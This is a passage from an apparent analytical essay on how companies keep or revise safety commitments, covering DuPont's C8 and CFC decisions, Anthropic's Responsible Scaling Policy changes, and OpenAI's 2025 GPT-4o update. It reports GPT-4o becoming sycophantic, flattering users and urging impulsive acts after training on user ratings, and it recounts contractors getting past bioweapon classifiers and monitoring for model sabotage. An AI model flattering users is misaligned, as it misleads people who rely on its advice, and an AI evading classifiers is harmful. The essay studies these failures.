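| Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | 2017 | $670.7 million | $31 million |
| Total | | About $1.14 billion | About $97 million |

The total is roughly $100 million. The incinerator, including its running costs, would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 value, so the break-even probability of being held liable is about 19 percent. If managers thought the chance was lower, they would have expected abatement to cost shareholders more than it saved them.

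The exact break-even probability depends on some debatable choices. The $18.8 million is based on the incinerator running forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8, the break-even probability would be about 15 percent. With the ten-year government interest rate of the time, 13.5 percent, it would be about 27 percent.

Shapira and Zingales put the harm to residents at $369 million in 1984 value, nearly 20 times the cost of the incinerator. They counted only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, and only six diseases that an independent science panel linked to C8 in 2012, including kidney and testicular cancer. They left out environmental damage and the suffering caused by illness. The estimate probably depends heavily on kidney cancer, for which they assume 21 extra cases a year, but abatement would still have been worthwhile for society if the harm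 were much smaller. If DuPont had expected to pay for the whole harm, a 5 percent chance of liability would have been enough to justify the incinerator. When penalties are small, a company that considers only money will accept even a guaranteed fine if complying costs more. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the incinerator in the 1984 documents would have treated only the exhaust from one set of dryers. By DuPont's count that year, the plant released about 16,000 pounds of C8 into the air and about the same amount into the river. If the incinerator had prevented a third of the harm, its benefit to residents would still have been more than six times its cost. But it would also have prevented only about a third of DuPont's liability, which would raise the company's break-even probability to more than half.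 This correction strengthens the claim that DuPont had little financial reason to build the incinerator.

### Lawsuits, regulators and reputation

Lawsuits, regulators and the risk to their reputation are supposed to deter companies from harming outsiders. Shapira and Zingales argue that all three failed to deter DuPont because it controlled most of the information about C8 and it took so long for anyone else to obtain it.

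The first lawsuit came from the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. The litigation owed a good deal of its success to luck. The Tennants found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. After the residents' settlement, their lawyers spent $70 million on a health study of the community, which supplied the evidence for the much larger settlement of 2017.

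If these four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent. Shapira and Zingales use this to suggest that managers in 1984 would have put the probability of liability below 19 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it gives only the chance that DuPont would be caught in this particular way. Another lawyer, a leak or a sick employee might have exposed it. Better evidence comes from a 1991 amnesty, which showed that keeping quiet had been common and fairly safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without the full penalty, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

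DuPont also worked to keep the probability low. One of its lawyers held workshops on what employees should not write down about C8. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Regulators depended on the companies to report what they knew. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let chemicals already in use stay on the market unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and usually only the company could supply that evidence. When DuPont later found C8 in the community above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. A state official who signed an agreement with DuPont over C8 later joined the consulting firm that DuPont had hired to carry out the agreement.

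Concern for reputation did little to restrain the individuals, because most were gone by the time the press took a serious interest in 2003. Shapira and Zingales traced the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984 and found that 19 had died or retired by then. They also searched the news coverage for the executives named in the documents and found only the chief medical officer, even though the medical staff had favored halting production. The local press was reluctant to criticize the area's largest employer. In 2015 DuPont moved the business responsible for C8 into a new company, Chemours, and began referring journalists to it.

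A larger penalty would raise L in the formula, but it would also give companies more reason to hide what they know, which would lower p. Shapira and Zingales would rather raise p, for example by giving a share of the penalty to employees who report pollution. They would also charge companies interest on damages for the years before a judgment, so that they no longer profit from delay.

### Did anyone do the sum?

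The formula shows that polluting could have been profitable, but it doesn't show that anyone at DuPont reasoned this way. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people, and they found no sign that the chief executive or the board took part. After questioning a later chief executive under oath, Bilott thought the executive had been unaware of the worst facts.

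The best evidence about the meeting is *C-8 Meeting Summary*, the memo Schmid wrote for colleagues the next day. It contains no estimate of the chance of being caught. Schmid recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", and the charts used at the meeting described it as neither a carcinogen nor a cause of birth defects. DuPont learned only in 1988 that C8 caused cancer in animals. Schmid called the basis for a decision subjective. He also predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate its emissions, using a method not yet developed that would not hurt the business.

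The managers may well have believed the danger was small. The company had encouraged that belief by leaving alarming findings out of the meeting materials and later refusing to fund further research. It had also set a limit for C8 in workplace air, but the meeting's charts listed no limit for the public.

Other parts of the memo support the idea that DuPont made a calculation. The group agreed that corporate image and liability would decide the matter. They defined liability as the additional amount DuPont would owe if it did nothing from then on, since it was already liable for the past 32 years. This is the right way to apply the formula, and it makes abatement look even less attractive, because no incinerator could reduce what the company already owed. Shapira and Zingales also cite a description of C8 as DuPont's "number one legal issue" to show that managers expected a heavy penalty.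 That evidence is weaker, because they date the remark to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another.

Schmid's account also suggests a more ordinary explanation. He expected the legal and medical departments to demand total elimination, since "they have no incentive to take another position", and the product group to reply that it could not afford this. He noted that the costs were small for the corporation as a whole. So the part of DuPont that would have paid for abatement would not have paid most of the damages. A division protecting its own budget could have kept polluting even if abatement would have saved the company money overall.

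The years after the meeting fit this explanation fairly well. In October 1983, *C-8 Environmental Status* (Raines, 1983) had assured managers that there were no known medical problems and that a substitute chemical would drastically reduce discharges to the river. Slides by Zipfel (1988) show that these discharges fell only from 21,700 pounds in 1983 to 19,100 in 1986. Total emissions, counted more broadly than in the 1984 figure, rose slightly, from 50,100 to 51,900 pounds. The slides also list a program to reduce emissions from the dryers and negotiations to buy Lubeck's water system. DuPont had plans to cut its emissions, but nobody with the power to insist that they be carried out seems to have had a strong reason to do so.

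### The same company and the ozone layer

Richard Heckert was vice chairman of DuPont when its managers met about C8, though there is no evidence that he knew of the meeting. He was chief executive from 1986 to 1989, and during that time the company agreed to give up one of its best-known products to protect the environment.

DuPont sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as Freon for refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The pledge resembled an AI lab's capability threshold, and DuPont spent the next decade arguing that the evidence had not met its condition.

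DuPont's position changed in stages. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze production at 1986 levels and to aim for a 50 percent cut in use by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In March 1988 DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

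DuPont said it was phasing out CFCs in response to recent advances in research (*Du Pont's position on CFCs*), and the timing supports this. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that two DuPont scientists began a review in June 1986 and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their conclusion. In mid-March 1988, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced the phase-out less than two weeks later.

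But DuPont had not always followed the science. When the National Academy of Sciences predicted 16 percent ozone depletion around 1980, the company helped organize a lobby against new rules. When later reports lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent, it stopped funding research on substitutes. In its 1986 review, it recommended only holding production steady, when EPA officials were saying that an 85 percent cut was needed to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere.

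The second explanation is that DuPont wanted rules that would bind its rivals too. In the late 1970s the United States had restricted CFCs in aerosols while European governments had not, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager for Freon thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. An international limit would at least apply to European producers too. This interest explains the kind of regulation DuPont supported better than the science does. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a critical account, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". AI executives who call for rules binding all developers have a similar interest.

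DuPont could also hope to make more money from substitutes. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and their inflation-adjusted price had stayed flat for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 the company patented a process for making the leading substitute, and that it applied for more than 20 further patents around the time of the treaty. DuPont denied that expiring CFC patents influenced its decision.

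Profit was less certain in 1986 than it looks now. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes, and the new plants would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even in March 1988, company officials thought replacements for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The 1987 treaty was also weaker than its reputation suggests. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial solution and argues that businesses, including those that used CFCs, helped strengthen it over the following years.

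The three explanations are compatible. New science and public alarm made regulation likely, and DuPont then chose the form of regulation that would hurt it least and might even help it. Without a worldwide limit, a company that gave up CFCs would have lost customers to competitors, however convinced its scientists were of the harm.

C8 had none of these advantages. Teflon was very profitable, no regulator was threatening to act, and the scientists who understood the danger worked for the companies that made and used the chemical. When 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop producing C8, DuPont started making its own.

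## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, and it promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. As with DuPont's pledge on CFCs, the company that made the promise would judge whether its condition had been met. Anthropic has since amended the policy eight times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause.

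### The promise and its escape clause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more dangerous models. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It calls for classifiers (separate AI programs that block dangerous exchanges), checks on anyone allowed to use a model without those classifiers, and security against theft. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

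A footnote in the policy allowed exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how they broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also argue to the US government for regulation.

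Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could help a skilled team design a new pathogen. Anthropic's security isn't ready, and a less careful rival is about to release a similar model. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would probably have had to wait, because an ordinary careless competitor is not the kind of emergency for which that text allowed an exception. Under the 2024 text, it could have used the exception. Under the 2026 text, it doesn't need an exception; it publishes its assessment of the risk and may go ahead.

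The table lists every version, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; longer interval between tests; first threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for help to state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define each level's tests in advance |
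| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause; added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapons |
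| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Rewrote the AI research threshold; limited who must see unredacted Risk Reports; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

The early record shows how easily one kind of failure turns into another. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four small shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which looks like a lapse. It had replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy, having read an ambiguous rule as allowing the change. And in one area its tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required, because its methods could not measure that margin with confidence.

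Anthropic judged that none of these four problems had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is easy to believe of the three-day delay. But it dealt with three of them by changing the rules. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months, resolved the ambiguity about tasks, and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic promised to change its practice only for the missing techniques.

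### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

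Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the promise to pause. Security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, which the old policy had required at a higher safety level, became a recommendation to the industry, as did making a "strong argument" that a highly capable model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

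It also added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives Anthropic's overall judgment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and its reasons for continuing. If those reasons rest largely on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

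Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every leading competitor can make such a case, it will match them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. This shifts the burden of proof, as happened on the eve of the Challenger launch, and the evidence will often be thin because companies rarely know much about their rivals' safeguards.

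Anthropic keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, and lists it beside the Responsible Scaling Policy on its website. This presumably means that California's SB 53 applies to the framework while the policy stays voluntary. A practical reason for having two documents is that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while the law defines it with specific thresholds. But keeping them separate also means that Anthropic could probably abandon a promise in the better-known policy without breaking the law.

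### Karnofsky's defense and the people who relied on the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a second reason for it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That could have given the public a falsely reassuring picture of the risk. People in Karnofsky's position rarely say this about their own company's safety rule, and his argument is strong.

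One of the policy's old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing is awkward, even though Anthropic published the sabotage assessment it had promised for models of this strength, which covered some of what the threshold would have required.

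Karnofsky also gave evidence that the old policy had worked. The ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions), took a great deal of effort to develop. Anthropic credits the policy with forcing it to prioritize this work. A company preparing a launch has many uses for its best engineers, and a rule that blocks the launch is a good way to get some of them working on safety.

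That evidence is a reason both to be proud of the old policy and to regret losing the pause. The work got done because failing to do it would have had serious consequences. The Roadmap is meant to create the same pressure through embarrassment alone, and it's too early to know whether it can. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, but neither was as hard as building the classifiers.

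Some of the strongest objections came from people who had taken the promise at face value. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company and that he should hold them to it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that his own earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses and had always treated such policies as a route to regulation. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company.)

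The two sides are partly talking about different things. As Karnofsky points out, the written policy was conditional from the start and Anthropic could always amend it. But in conversation, employees apparently described something much closer to an unconditional commitment. One critic went further, arguing that a company that can rewrite its conditions for pausing whenever it likes has not committed to pause at all. That is true of every voluntary framework, and Anthropic would have done better to say so in 2023.

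Williams and Freund, analysts at GovAI, disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger, and that a Risk Report that admits to high risk while defending a release would get less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an open admission that Anthropic would not pause alone to a promise it would probably escape through the exception. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

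They have a good argument for changing the policy in 2026, but it doesn't excuse letting people believe the promise for two and a half years.

### Eleven months without filters

When Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to keep its ASL-3 protections, the biological-weapons classifiers were not running on a large part of its traffic.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help Anthropic improve its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

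The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. When a classifier marked an exchange as dangerous, the system neither stopped the exchange nor stored the warning, so nobody reviewing the logs would have seen anything wrong. The two safeguards were supposed to back each other up, but both depended on this flag. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

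Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed sufficiently trusted users to work without the usual classifiers, as long as Anthropic controlled their access and monitored them. The contractors met neither condition. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. Nothing suggests that whoever wrote this knew about the contractors, so this was a lapse in the strict sense.

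After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors and staff had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

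That is probably right, though the review has limits. Staff read only 92 of the flagged transcripts, and the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognized as dangerous. Someone who joined a vendor to get help with a weapon would have had good reason to disguise the questions as an exercise. No harm seems to have followed, but a near miss also causes no harm, and NASA's managers were too reassured by theirs.

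Anthropic instead wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now says the risk was low. The February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. Lehman's stress tests had a similar omission, but Anthropic published its error.

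Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken the model itself or any customer data.

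### Moving the thresholds

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately funded teams with expert support. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the world's few hundred or so specialists. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold.

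This partly resembles Lehman raising its limit, because Anthropic raised the required ability at about the time its models were approaching the old threshold. But the same edit also lowered the required level of harm. The February version applied only to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19, while the May version includes weapons with effects comparable to it. It isn't clear that any model had crossed the old threshold as written. Crossing it would also have required fairly little of Anthropic, which had promised only to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers. That makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the wording to escape a burdensome duty.

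In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz raises a more general objection. He thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one route to a weapon. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he now expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He would like companies to honor a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, because otherwise they will find a reason to make an exception every time. He also says that if companies can never loosen a rule, they won't make it strict in the first place, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release.

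The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed more often. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it go three times as far. The combined effect is that of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, and two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. The pace of progress has therefore doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold increase, and an 18-fold increase is not nearly enough.

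Under Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, the threshold is not met if AI is helping a great deal but other sources of progress decline, so that the total rate stays the same. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The reasoning is sound, and Anthropic explained it openly. The change also narrowed the threshold one week before the date on which Anthropic's models would be measured for its next Risk Report.

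### How fast is twice as fast?

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work involved. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's argument relied on a survey with several problems, including a missing answer that Anthropic had miscounted. Anthropic planned corrections, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same conclusion.

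The August report acknowledged that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

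The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it left out how close the figure was to Anthropic's threshold and how unsure the company was about it. Readers needed both to judge whether Anthropic was about to cross it. The closest parallel is the chart that Lehman's chief financial officer edited for the board. The episode is best described as a mild reinterpretation, since Anthropic kept the threshold but chose the reading of uncertain data under which it did not yet apply.

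On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. It is most worried about a later stage, in which a single year might bring the effect of a thousand times more computing, or vastly more.

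On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

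Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a few days later, on November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so Anthropic was following it, and in the more cautious direction.

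Karnofsky had argued that a company would be more honest about crossing a threshold if it didn't have to stop work as a result. Nine months later Anthropic declared that it had crossed one, which he could fairly count in his favor. But METR had just published its findings, and a company that misleads investors in a share offering can face lawsuits, so Anthropic might have made the same statement under the old rules. On the other hand, METR might never have got such access without the new rules.

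### What crossing the threshold triggers

Crossing it does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3.4, the company has to carry out its security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for signs of sabotage by people or models. It has to test its models systematically for dangerous goals. Its own staff must become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It also has to publish Risk Reports on all of this and have at least one independent outside expert review them. Some of these requirements were already goals in the Roadmap.

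The policy is less clear about a second consequence, which concerns its duties for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. It requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers such a model, and the surviving promises to delay apply only to these models. In November Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold but that its newest model had not. On a strict reading, then, no current model is highly capable and those duties have not begun, though Anthropic could decide that they have. Its decision will be a fairly good test of whether it reads its rules narrowly when a broad reading would be to its disadvantage.

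Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review at any time, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. These powers are useful, but the Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. It also cannot stop work. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and the Trust is only consulted on changes to the policy. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust's powers fall well short of the independent authority that two inquiries told NASA to create.

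### Why Anthropic changed its rules

The evidence for incentives is strongest for version 3.0, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. If it paused, the company would lose customers and influence, while much of the harm a pause might prevent would fall on other people. Anthropic would therefore have had a reason to make the argument about reckless rivals whether or not it was true, though this does not show that the argument is wrong.

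The 2026 episodes have more to do with metrics. Nobody identified the contractors' traffic as somewhere harm could occur, so the assessment left it out. The research threshold was hard to define precisely, and Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer measure improvement because its models had reached the maximum score. People can then disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company's interests can influence the answer without anyone being dishonest.

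There is little public sign that fear for careers played a part. The August report included a critical review that Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, wrote at the company's request, using internal messages and documents. According to that review, senior people argued both for and against raising the rating for the risk of misaligned models from very low to low, and Anthropic raised it. At Nokia, people would probably not have voiced such a disagreement in the meeting. But outsiders see only what Anthropic chooses to publish, so it would be hard for them to tell whether employees were afraid.

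Anthropic's record is mixed on the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for policy revisions. The largest change made the policy more permissive, and Anthropic cited competition as a reason, though not any particular rival's release. Several smaller changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the Trust new powers and adding a duty to disclose redactions. The test also leaves out what may be the most common trigger for Anthropic's revisions, a model getting close to a threshold. Anthropic changed its security standard in the month it first had to apply it, and removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after saying it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached it. As a model gets close to a threshold, staff learn what is wrong with the wording, but the threshold also becomes inconvenient, and an outsider can't easily tell which of the two led to the revision.

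Sunk capability may matter more from now on. According to Mowshowitz's account of the share offering, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The research threshold is a warning about the same process, so any future rule that halted work at that threshold would also halt the plan Anthropic has presented to its investors.

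## OpenAI: product metrics, disputed rules and a paused model

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped part of its work on a new model because of what the model might be able to do. OpenAI's earlier record gave little reason to expect this.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work within four years. The promise had no yearly schedule, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about six people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for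 chips. If so, the shortfall was hardly an oversight, because the team had kept asking for more.

Also in May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company then dropped the clause and released former employees from it.

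OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now gives employees a formal way to object. They can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results. But a company can still override a concern after hearing it, as OpenAI did the same month it published this version of the framework.

### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for very personal advice.

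OpenAI explained the decision in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the company has a model write answers and scores them on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. It then trains the model to write more answers like those that scored well. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

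Suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main measure and 4 on popularity, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two measures count equally, the flattering one wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model toward flattery. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

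Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

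Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which they called a "vibe check", and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user test could not have settled whether the testers were right. Flattery makes people like a model more, at least for a while, so a good score was to be expected even if they were. The scores outweighed the testers' concern partly because the concern was not expressed in numbers. Roger Boisjoly had the same trouble the night before the Challenger launch, when he could not quantify his concern.

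The testers' warning was less clear than it looks in hindsight. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI already knew about the danger in general but had not turned that knowledge into a test that an update had to pass. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behavior discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

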